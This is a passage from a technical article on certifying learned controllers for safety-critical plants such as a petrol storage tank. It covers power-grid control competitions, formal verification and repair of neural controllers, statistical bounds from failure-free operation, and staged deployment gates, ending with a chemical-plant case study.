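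The 2021 competition also tested whether agents could warn a human in time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a score based 70% on operating cost and 30% on alarms. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35. Each alarm used up part of a limited "attention budget", so an agent could not raise alarms all the time. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for 2 to 8 hours.

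The two best agents each got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures. In the other three, its last alarm came about ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. If a controller relies on an on-call operator, those three weeks matter more than the 16 successes, because the operator would have had almost no chance to help. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

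The organisers of the 2022 competition calibrated the score so that an agent that did nothing got 0 and one that completed every episode got 80. According to *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), a score of 100 also required minimal energy losses and operating costs. In that paper's tests on this scale, a simple greedy agent averaged 37.9 and six more elaborate agents averaged between 37.1 and 41.8, so all seven fell far short of completing every episode.

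The 2022 winner combined a learned agent for switching with a conventional optimiser for power station output. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* that, on a grid with 118 substations, the combination had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for the optimiser alone, and cut the cost of changing power station output by 60%. They then tested switching plans on days when the wind differed from the forecast, either by 10% everywhere or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced overloads, but a small share did much worse than doing nothing. Fuxjäger and colleagues call the resulting overloads potentially disastrous and propose that a human approve each action.

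The competitions ran until 2023, but research on the same task continues. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reports an agent that kept the grid running for 98.43% of the simulated time on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. Its reward recorded only whether the grid survived. It lasted for 7,937 of 8,064 steps, while an agent whose reward combined several objectives lasted for 4,484. A one-line reward is also easier for a certifier to check.

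However, 98.43% is a share of time, not a share of runs without a blackout. The same average would result if every simulated four-week run ended in a blackout about ten and a half hours early. The figure also averages the best points of four training runs, which probably overstates the agent's performance. The grid had only 14 substations, while Zetto and colleagues note that real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

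None of these results shows how an agent would cope with bad data. The agents in 2021 saw the complete state of the grid at every step, so they never faced faults such as a frozen gauge. The opponent disconnected one line at a time, always one of the same ten. The simulator, Grid2Op, does include many real constraints, such as limits on how fast power stations can change their output, but *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on the same simulator, describes its demand and generation data as realistic "under ideal conditions". The competitions show that learned agents can find useful switching actions, but they don't provide a failure rate that a certifier could use for a real grid.

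### Deploy, abstain or reject

A depot has to decide whether to install a controller, not rank it against others as a competition does. DEPLOY-RL, a method by Jang and colleagues, uses four steps to approve a controller, reject it or abstain.

**Scoring.** The method simulates the controller under stresses such as sensor noise, delay and drift, and scores each run:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

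Tail risk measures the worst outcomes, and recovery time is a fraction of the run's length. A run fails if it scores below 0.8.

**Searching for the boundary.** DEPLOY-RL searches for the stresses at which the controller starts to fail. Suppose a controller closes a tank's inlet when the gauge reads 13.90 m, and the level must stay below 14.00 m. With an accurate gauge, the controller fails if the valve takes more than 3 minutes 20 seconds to act. If the gauge reads 5 cm low, that limit drops to 1 minute 40 seconds. Hundreds of simulated fills with a valve that takes one minute to act would reveal neither limit. DEPLOY-RL fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then chooses a next run whose predicted score is close to 0.8 but uncertain, and whose stress is likely under the deployment contract. It needed 152 runs on average, compared with 185 to 320 for three other methods.

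**Calibrating the risk.** A small neural network uses the search results to predict the risk that the controller is unsafe, meaning it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios. The prediction may be too low, so the method adjusts it using conformal calibration. It makes predictions for 500 other controllers, compares them with results from fresh simulations, and then adds a margin large enough to cover the underestimate for about 90% of controllers.

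**Giving the verdict.** If the margin is 0.02, a controller with a predicted risk of 0.01 has an upper bound of 0.03. This is below the 0.05 limit, so the verdict is to deploy. A predicted risk of 0.04 gives an upper bound of 0.06, so the method abstains and leaves the fallback controller running. It rejects a controller with a predicted risk of 0.20.

Jang and colleagues tested this on two simulated processes. The papermaking process has 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and the controller must keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark, has 52 measurements, 12 controls and 21 kinds of disturbance. Of the approved controllers, 3.7% were unsafe in papermaking and 5.1% in the chemical process. The option to abstain made the largest difference. Without it, the average unsafe share across the two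 processes rose from 4.4% to 16.4%.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these measurements. It ensures that a controller has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. If the method approves 50 of 100 controllers, 10 of those 50 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee also requires that the controller under test come from the same kind of training process as the 500 controllers used for calibration. A depot that trains 50 controllers and submits only the best breaks this condition. The calibration data must be separate from the data used for the boundary search and for training the risk predictor, and the contract must describe the plant correctly. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%. When they differed by 30%, unsafe approvals reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. Jang and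 colleagues therefore recommend also running an approved controller in shadow mode.

The scoring formula doesn't suit the tank, because a controller could break its limits 40% of the time and still score 0.8 if the other two terms were zero. A depot that used DEPLOY-RL should count any overfill as a failed run.

### Proving what the closed loop can do

Testing checks one run at a time, while formal verification tries to cover every possible run with a mathematical proof. For a neural controller, the proof has to include the plant as well as the network, because each command changes the next measurement.

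A very small network is enough to show how this works. Suppose it sets the tank's flow once a minute from a gauge reading that may be up to 5 cm wrong, and the valve responds at once:

z = 0.5 × (13.90 − reading)

flow = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 0.25)

Each "max" is one unit of a kind common in neural networks. Together, the units give full flow up to a reading of 13.40 m, then gradually reduce it to zero at 13.90 m.

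Reachability analysis calculates every level the tank could reach. Suppose the level starts anywhere from 13.00 to 13.50 m and nobody is drawing petrol off. The reading then lies between 12.95 and 13.55 m, so the flow lies between 0.175 and 0.25 cubic metres a second. After one minute, the level must be between 13.02 and 13.53 m. The calculation then repeats from this new range.

Tracking the levels as a single wide range soon gives a false alarm, because the calculation combines the highest level with the flow that the network would command at the lowest. After 17 steps, the range extends past 14.00 m. Dividing the range into strips 1 cm wide solves the problem, because each strip gets nearly the right flow, and no strip ever rises above 13.96 m. Once a further step adds no new levels, the proof covers all future steps. A failed proof is not evidence that a controller is dangerous, because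 the calculation may be too coarse.

The other approach is to find a certificate function, which proves safety without following the level through time. For the tank, the function can be C = L − 13.95, where L is the level. It is negative at every starting level and positive at every level above 14.00 m. The proof then only has to show that C can't go from negative or zero to positive. Between 13.45 and 13.95 m, even a reading that is 5 cm too low gives a flow of at most 0.5 × (13.95 − L), so one minute later

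L(next) ≤ L + 0.06 × (13.95 − L) ≤ 13.95

Below 13.45 m, a minute at full flow adds only 3 cm, too little to reach 13.95 m. For larger plants, such functions are hard to find. Researchers sometimes train a second network to propose one, then use a separate program to check the condition for every state.

Both proofs assume that the gauge is never wrong by more than 5 cm. If the gauge freezes at 13.00 m, this verified network commands full flow until something else closes the inlet. The proof also fails if the valve responds more slowly than the model assumes, or if the network changes.

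The main practical limit is the size of the system. If an analyst divides the range of each variable into 100 parts, the tank has 100 boxes to check, a plant with two variables has 10,000, and the Tennessee Eastman process, with its 52 measurements, has 10^104. Verification programs follow only the boxes that the plant might reach, but Kresse and colleagues still describe their test problems as relatively low-dimensional: cruise control for a car, docking in two dimensions, and steering a car towards a goal. A single tank or pump may be small enough to verify this way, but a whole power grid is far too large.

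### Repairing a controller that fails the proof

When a proof fails, developers usually retrain the network, which can introduce new faults elsewhere. The verification-guided repair that Kresse and colleagues published in 2026 changes only the commands that block the proof. It uses a type of network that gives one fixed command for each small box of inputs. When the reachability analysis finds a box that might lead to danger, the program looks for a safer command there. If none exists, it goes back a step and tries again.

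Suppose the tank's valve takes 4 minutes to close and the network requests full flow until the level reaches 13.95 m. Starting to close the valve at 13.99 m would be too late to keep the level below 14.00 m. The program would go back to the highest level at which closing the valve is still early enough, about 13.88 m, and change the commands from there up. It would then repeat the analysis, because the new commands may lead the plant into different states.

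The car-steering controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The program repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 boxes, some of which the simulated runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the possible violations there were real but rare faults or false alarms from a cautious calculation. For cruise control, verifying and repairing a controller took 19 seconds when the program was given only the requirement that the cars must not collide. The average performance of the five repaired controllers also improved.

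Local repairs save a certifier some work, because outside the changed boxes the controller gives the same commands as before. The closed loop still needs new tests, since one different command can change everything that follows. The method doesn't apply to an ordinary neural network without modification, so a developer has to choose a suitable type of controller before training.

### Replacing the network with a readable controller

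The two-unit network fills the tank at full flow up to 13.40 m, then reduces the flow steadily to zero at 13.90 m. An engineer could write that rule directly and work out what it does when the gauge freezes. If a larger network also has a readable equivalent, a certifier may not need to examine the network.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to run the 14-substation grid, then fitted a decision tree to the network's choices in stressed conditions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and this one had 100 possible endings. Over 100 simulated three-week periods, the network kept the grid running to the end in 37, the tree in 59, and doing nothing in 3.

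Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree outperformed the network it copied because the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. The network also relied heavily on two actions, which made it easy to imitate, and a better network might be harder to replace. The tree agreed with the network's first choice in only 78.3% of test states, so evidence about the network doesn't carry over to the tree. In one successful run, the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate that still needs safety limits and a fallback.

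Another option is to write a readable controller from scratch. Wei and colleagues asked coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, to design controllers for 13 simulated systems. Each agent had an hour to produce one file of code without neural networks. The agents matched trained networks on three walking and hopping robots, but only in 1 of 9 sessions for the hopper and 3 of 9 each for the walker and the humanoid. All three humanoid controllers that matched the networks failed when the motors were 20% weaker.

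When the task required robustness as well as performance, 2 of 9 sessions on the humanoid succeeded, while a network trained on varied physics failed. Under hard pushes, a trained network passed but no written controller did. The agents did much better on a line of 20 vehicles that must keep their spacing, where 47 of 53 controllers with a textbook design passed. The tank has more in common with that problem than with a walking robot, though the benchmark includes no power, water or fuel system.

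The benchmark also gives a good reason to keep some tests hidden from the designer. Of the 115 failed sessions, 42 had reached the required 90% success rate in their last run on the five visible test cases but missed it on the 40 hidden ones. Passing all five visible cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 45%. Passing all 40 hidden cases lowers that bound to about 7%, which is still far too high for the tank.

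A readable controller is not guaranteed to be safe, and the benchmark doesn't check any of its controllers by formal proof. But a readable controller makes the other checks easier, so a certifier should ask the developer to show that they tried one. Rule-based agents have also done well on power grids. The runner-up in the 2021 competition relied mainly on rules and simulation, and it survived as many weeks as the winner.

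### Testing the complete system

A controller can pass every test on its own and still fail after installation. Suppose the network takes flow in cubic metres a second, but the depot's system sends it in cubic metres an hour. At full flow, the network would receive 900 instead of 0.25. The depot can find such errors by running the real control computer with simulated gauges and valves, and by triggering each handover to the PID loop and the cut-off. It should also repeat the tests with the run-time safety filter switched off, because the filter can hide repeated requests for too much flow.

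Imrie and colleagues recommend logging the sequence of states that led to each error. For the tank, the log should cover at least the previous half hour of readings, along with the requested and applied flows.

The depot also needs to know which changes would make its evidence out of date:

| Evidence | A change that ends it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator tests | The valve takes 6 minutes to close instead of 4 | Correct the simulator, repeat the tests and retrain if they fail |
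| DEPLOY-RL verdict | Gauge faults become more common than the contract assumes | Update the contract and recalibrate |
| Reachability proof or certificate function | A gauge error exceeds 5 cm | Repeat the proof with a larger error; rely on the cut-off for a frozen gauge |
| Tests of a readable controller | An engineer edits one of its rules | Test the edited version as a new controller |

Retraining the network invalidates every item in the table that concerns it, even if nothing at the depot has changed. The simulator's validation still holds unless the new policy takes the simulated tank into conditions in which nobody has compared it with the real tank.

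## How much failure-free operation proves

Simulation and proof can establish a failure rate only for a model of the tank. The safety calculation requires that, on the real tank, the learned controller have no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. In principle, operating hours can establish this, because the longer the controller runs without a dangerous failure, the stronger the evidence that such failures are rare. A dangerous failure is any episode in which the controller would have let the petrol reach the independent cut-off at 14.83 m, even if someone or something intervened first.

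### The bound for a clean record

Suppose dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that neither the controller nor its working conditions change. The chance of getting through T hours without a failure is then

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

At a rate of 0.001 an hour, for example, the chance of 1,000 clean hours is 37% and the chance of 3,000 is 5%. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set the chance to 5% and solve for λ:

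e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

After T hours without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/T with 95% confidence. If the rate were 3/T or higher, T hours would pass without a failure at most one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that the controller is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the trial.

Running for 840 hours, or five weeks, without a failure supports only a failure rate below about 0.0036 an hour, which is one failure every 12 days. A year without a failure supports a rate below about 0.00034 an hour, or one failure every four months.

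To show a failure rate of 0.00001 an hour, the depot needs 300,000 failure-free hours. That takes about 34 years on one plant, or about 1.7 years on twenty comparable plants. Counting deliveries instead of hours doesn't shorten the time. At 100 deliveries a year, the same rate is one failure in about 1,140 deliveries, and showing it takes about 3,400 failure-free deliveries, or 34 years. Showing a rate of 0.00000001 an hour, close to what the controller would need if it were also the only system handling the emergency stop, takes about 34,000 plant-years.

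If one failure occurs, the bound comes from the chance of at most one failure, e^(−λT) × (1 + λT), which drops to 5% when λT is 4.74. The upper bound on λ is then 4.74/T, so showing a failure rate of at most 0.00001 per hour takes 54 plant-years instead of 34. With two failures, it takes 72.

The depot also has to fix its rule before the trial starts. Suppose it plans 300,000 hours but extends the trial to 474,000 if there is one failure. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 0.00001 per hour has a 5% chance of passing the original trial and a further 2.6% chance of failing once and then completing the extension without another failure. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, and more extensions would raise it further.

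### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation implies about the next one. If an observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

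t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 840 failure-free hours, its chance of getting through the following year without failing is only 9%. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before the program had an even chance of completing another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement at that level for airliner systems, a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They consider it reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

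Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear takes too long to reach the required reliability. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the mission target, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early,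 so each later fix takes longer and gains less. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program.

Faster testing helps more with a tank than with an aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to show that it meets the mission target, even if each test took a tenth of a second. With one input a day, it would need 1.3 years. The tank's controller sets the flow once a minute, so 300,000 hours contain 18 million decisions, and a simulator that took a tenth of a second per decision would finish in three weeks. But those hours count only if the simulator presents the same mix of situations as the plant, including frozen gauges.

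According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini discuss designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred analysts from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The tank's separate shutdown follows the same principle, and it relaxes the controller's target to a rate that Butler and Finelli class as moderate.

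### Using what the assessor already knows

The main reply to the 1993 papers is that an assessor usually has evidence about a controller before it reaches the plant. By then, engineers have reviewed its design, simulated it and perhaps proved something about it. Bayesian inference can combine that evidence with the operating record, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify all of those probabilities, and when the record contains few or no failures, the made-up ones can determine the result.

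Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for the statements they can defend. It then considers every prior distribution that fits those statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars with two statements. One is the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The other is a minimum rate that no real system could beat, for example because tyres and engines fail. Written for hours instead of miles, the confidence that the rate is below a claimed value p after T clean hours is at least

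θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

The claimed p must be higher than ε. The formula assumes the worst case consistent with the statements. If the controller met its goal, it only just did so. If it missed, its failure rate is barely above p, which is unacceptable but gives it a better chance of completing the trial without a failure than any other unacceptable rate would.

Suppose the tank's assessor is 90% sure that the controller's rate is at most 0.000001 an hour, and the claim is the usual 0.00001. After 83,000 clean hours:

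- A controller at the goal had a 92% chance of a clean record, and 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828.
- A controller just above the claimed rate had a 43.6% chance, and 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.0436.
- The confidence is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.0436), or 95%.

The prior evidence cuts the time from 34 plant-years to 9.5, or less than six months on twenty plants. In the car example, showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death if there is no prior evidence. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than with no prior evidence, because the method treats the other 90% as doubt. For the tank, even a prior of 50% gives 37 years, slightly longer than the simple bound.

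### When the prior is wrong

The shorter trial is easier for a bad controller to pass. One with a failure rate just above 0.00001 per hour would get through 300,000 hours without a failure 5% of the time, but through 83,000 hours 44% of the time. If only half of the controllers being assessed meet the goal, the clean record justifies 68% confidence, although the assessor reports 95%. An assessor who starts 95% sure needs no operating hours, because with no hours the formula returns the prior.

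The result therefore depends on how the 90% prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on verified safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, the quality of development, and how often similar systems turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the last of these: an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90%. But confirming that each of those eight controllers had a rate below 0.000001 would have required running each one for about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a failure. A formal proof can replace some of that operating record, but only for the conditions it assumes, such as a gauge error of no more than 5 cm. For a neural network that controls a valve, a 90% prior on a rate this low looks very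 hard to defend at present.

With a strong prior, a failure also adds more to the required hours of operation. Suppose the tank's assessor sets the minimum rate at one failure in a billion hours. After one failure, the requirement rises from 83,000 hours to about a million, or 114 plant-years, which is twice what the simple bound requires in that case. The method allows for the possibility that any controller meeting its goal would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that this one missed it.

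In a 2026 application to a learned system, Salako and Muhammad assess a car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by braking unnecessarily. If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred but has no minimum rate for each kind, one failure cuts the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. With a minimum rate for each kind, confidence can recover, but this can take about a thousand times more operation than an analysis that combines the two kinds would require, so the combined analysis is not as cautious as it looks. A depot should therefore record missed high levels and needless closures separately from the first day.

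### Twenty plants running one network

Pooling the records of twenty plants assumes that the plants are interchangeable. Each plant contributes about 15,000 hours in 1.7 years, which by itself supports only a failure rate below 0.0002 per hour. The pooled figure of 0.00001 per hour is an average, so one plant with unreliable gauges could have a failure rate up to twenty times higher and still not have failed yet.

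If all the plants run the same network, they share its faults, and one event can trigger a fault at all of them at once. Suppose a regional power dip hits all twenty plants about once in ten years, and the network mishandles it every time. That alone causes 0.0000114 failures an hour at each plant, which is more than the target allows. But the chance of no dip in any given 1.7 years is 84%, so this controller would probably pass. Under the simple bound, such a controller should pass only 5% of the time. Running twenty plants for 1.7 years also covers at most two winters, compared with 34 winters for one plant run for 34 years.

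Training a different network for each plant doesn't solve the problem, because the depots could no longer pool their operating hours as evidence about one controller, and the networks might still fail together. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others.

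### Retraining and the count

Salako and Muhammad apply their results only to the period between significant software updates, and the same limit applies to the simple bound. If the owner of the twenty plants retrains the shared network every winter, each version accumulates at most 175,200 hours of operation, which supports a rate below 0.000017. The owner would need 35 plants to show a rate below 0.00001 before the next retraining. A controller that learns continuously has no fixed version whose hours can be counted. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) conclude in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* that most such systems will need continuous certification because they are unlikely to keep behaving as they did when first certified.

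Discarding the old version's hours can be wasteful if the new version is nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state how sure they are that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version of the tank's controller has 83,000 clean hours and a 90% prior. The new version then needs another 24,000 clean hours (2.8 plant-years) if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse, or 219,000 hours (25 plant-years) if they are 80% sure.

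The new version surprisingly needs 25 years, far more than the 9.5 the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect with cars. The new version needs longer because it has only a comparison with its predecessor, whereas the old version had a strong prior of its own. An assessor who has direct evidence about the new version should use that too. A good trend is not enough for 99% confidence, because a system that improves on average can still get worse with any one update.

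The simplest policy after a failure and a fix is to reset the count of failure-free operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The earlier failure should stay in the file because it is evidence about how well the developers' methods work.

### Quiet months

Suppose the controller completes 1,000 fills without a failure, but only ten of them involve difficulties such as a gauge fault or a sudden change in the pipeline's flow. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for all the fills together, but 26% for the ten difficult ones. If a hard winter makes one fill in ten difficult, the record is consistent with a failure rate from difficult fills that could be as high as one in every 39 fills of all kinds.

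*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a related method to systems built from language models. The assessor divides the work into classes by difficulty, estimates a failure probability for each class, and combines the estimates while allowing for uncertainty about how often each class occurs in use. A depot could do the same and state the bound for each class in its permit application, which would make it obvious that ten difficult fills are too few.

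Long spells of easy conditions also undermine the assumption that each hour is an independent test. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, confidence rises at first as failure-free operation accumulates, but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because persistent easy conditions become a better explanation for the long run of successes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases in which a failure-free record gives less confidence than one with a few failures. This makes sense if the failures show that the trial included hard conditions.

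### Counting interventions and near misses

When an operator steps in to prevent a failure, the record stays clean even though the controller made a dangerous error. If the operator catches nine in ten of these errors, a year without failures supports a rate below 0.00034 for the operator and controller together, but only below 0.0034 for the controller alone. If nobody has measured how many errors the operator catches, the clean year gives no useful bound for the controller. The depot therefore has to reconstruct what would have happened without each intervention.

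Suppose operators cut the flow 12 times in a year. A reconstruction shows that nine of these interventions were unnecessary and one prevented the petrol from reaching the cut-off, while two are unclear. The bound is 0.00054 an hour if only the necessary intervention counts as a failure, and 0.00089 if the two unclear ones count as well. The depot should use the higher figure until it settles the unclear cases. An assessor should check the nine, because the depot has an interest in calling interventions unnecessary.

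The raw number of interventions is a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous, and that the log omits dangers nobody notices. As a controller improves, people may trust it more and watch it less closely, so the count could fall because the controller makes fewer errors or because people catch fewer of them. A company that treats the count as a target also has a reason to reduce interventions whether or not safety improves.

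*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted trends to 51 months of driver takeovers in Waymo's self-driving cars. Such a trend can help a company plan its next trial, but if the latest update made the system worse, the forecast won't change until failures appear.

A depot could learn from near misses by logging every fill in which the level passes 14.50 m and looking for the cause. To estimate a failure rate from that log, it would need to know how many near misses occur per failure, and that ratio may change with every retraining. Some failures, such as those caused by a frozen gauge, give no such warning. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress gradually becomes too high.

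### What the hours can support

The tank's tolerable rate is one overfill in 10,000 years. If the controller runs longer without failure, the depot can assume it will place fewer demands on the shutdown, which makes the shutdown's target easier to meet.

| Clean record | Demands on the shutdown per year, at most | Shutdown may fail on |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 | 1 in 310,000 |
| 1 plant-year | 3 | 1 in 30,000 |
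| 34 plant-years | 0.088 | 1 in 880 |
| 34,000 plant-years | 0.000088 | Every demand |

Showing that the controller is safe enough without a shutdown, as in the last row, would take more failure-free operation than a company could accumulate. A company with many similar tanks can accumulate the 34 plant-years, provided it keeps the network unchanged, counts difficult fills separately and treats every unexplained intervention as a failure. It can establish the shutdown's reliability separately, from test closures and from failure records for the valve and gauge.

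The working rule is therefore to use operating hours to support the assumed rate at which the controller places demands on the safety layer. Operating hours can support the whole safety claim only where the harm is minor enough to tolerate fairly often. If the depot accepts one seriously late delivery a year, three years without one are enough to show that the controller meets that limit. To show by counting overfills that they happen no more than once in 10,000 years, the depot would need 30,000 plant-years without one.

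## Moving from advice to control in a working plant

The operating hours used to estimate a controller's failure rate have to come from a working plant, and the first hours are the riskiest because the controller has no record yet. A trial therefore increases the controller's influence gradually, from shadow mode to advisory mode to closed-loop operation. Closed-loop operation begins with an operator watching, then extends to longer periods and a wider range of conditions. Companies have put learned controllers in charge of equipment at two petrochemical sites in Japan, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and Google's data centres.

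### Gates for the tank

A gate is a condition, written before the trial, that the controller must meet before it gets more influence. At 100 deliveries a year, the depot might set these gates for its tank:

| Stage | Entry condition | What the depot measures | Who can stop the controller | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Simulator tests complete; an inspector confirms that the controller has no connection to the valve | Requested flow against actual flow; late or missing data | Any engineer, with no effect on the tank | 50 deliveries; engineers have explained every difference above 0.05 cubic metres a second |
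| Advisory | Trained operators; each recommendation comes with a predicted level | Recommendations accepted and refused; time taken to decide; deliberate errors caught | Operator, by ignoring it | 50 deliveries; operators refuse 29 deliberate errors in a row |
| Supervised closed loop, lowered target | Cut-off, PID handover and stop button tested with the controller connected | Highest level; every intervention; requested against applied flow | Operator or dispatcher, without asking anyone; safety layer | 25 deliveries, none passing 11.83 m |
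| Supervised closed loop, normal target | Target restored and readings checked | The same, plus handovers to the PID loop | The same | 100 deliveries across a full year, ten with a real or simulated gauge fault; every intervention reconstructed |
| On-call closed loop | Drills show a takeover within 15 minutes | Time from alert to stopped flow; missed alerts | On-call operator or dispatcher; safety layer | 100 deliveries; an assessor outside the project accepts the record |

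The five stages take 325 deliveries, or three and a quarter years. Even then, the gates can only detect gross errors. For example, 25 clean deliveries rule out only a failure rate above about 11%. The independent cut-off therefore has to keep the tank safe, starting with the first closed-loop fill.

In the advisory stage, the depot slips in wrong recommendations, such as full flow when the two gauges disagree. It does this when the tank level is around 8 m, so an operator who accepts one still has nearly four hours before the tank overflows. If operators refuse 29 in a row, the depot can be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten, the figure used earlier to count an operator as a layer of protection. If they accept one, the depot needs 45 refusals out of 46 for the same confidence.

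The lowered target lets operators leave the controller alone for longer. Engineers add 3.00 m to the readings the controller receives, so it tries to stop the fill at 11.00 m instead of 14.00 m, while every protection stays at its real level. The controller has failed if the petrol passes 11.83 m, because in a normal fill it would have reached the cut-off. But the tank still has 3.17 m of space, or about 105 minutes at full flow, and the operator needs 12 minutes to stop the pipeline. If someone forgets to remove the offset afterwards, the tank stops filling 3 m early, which wastes space but is safe.

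Shadow mode cannot reveal an error in the learned controller that would take an hour to build up, because the plant responds only to the old controller or the operator, who keep bringing it back to ordinary conditions. The old controller's records can also be misleading. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a neural network that predicted a cooling plant's behaviour well on past data, even though its predictions often did not depend on the commands at all. The old controller had rarely varied its commands, so the network could predict well without learning their effects.

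Engineers found the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. A score based on a few dozen such relationships became the main test for deploying a new model. The depot can test the controller's predicted levels the same way. Raising the proposed flow by 0.05 cubic metres a second should raise the predicted level after ten minutes by 6 cm.

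### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes. They tried to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while replacing as much steam as possible with waste heat.

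Conventional control had not achieved this. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID control works poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and that control based on a process model works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in composition. When rain or snow suddenly changed the air temperature, an experienced operator had to step in. Yokogawa sells the alternative, but the plant's own staff also say they had tried and failed to automate the valves by conventional means.

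The learned controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. They first tried it on a training rig of three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. For the column, engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and let the algorithm learn in it by trial and error. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that FKDPP reached stable control of simulated processes such as distillation within about 30 learning iterations. Learning this fast means the controller can be retrained with little effort, but it isn't evidence that the result is safe.

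The team then checked the controller against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. With live data, they also checked product quality and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its commands. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training it. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's main control system.

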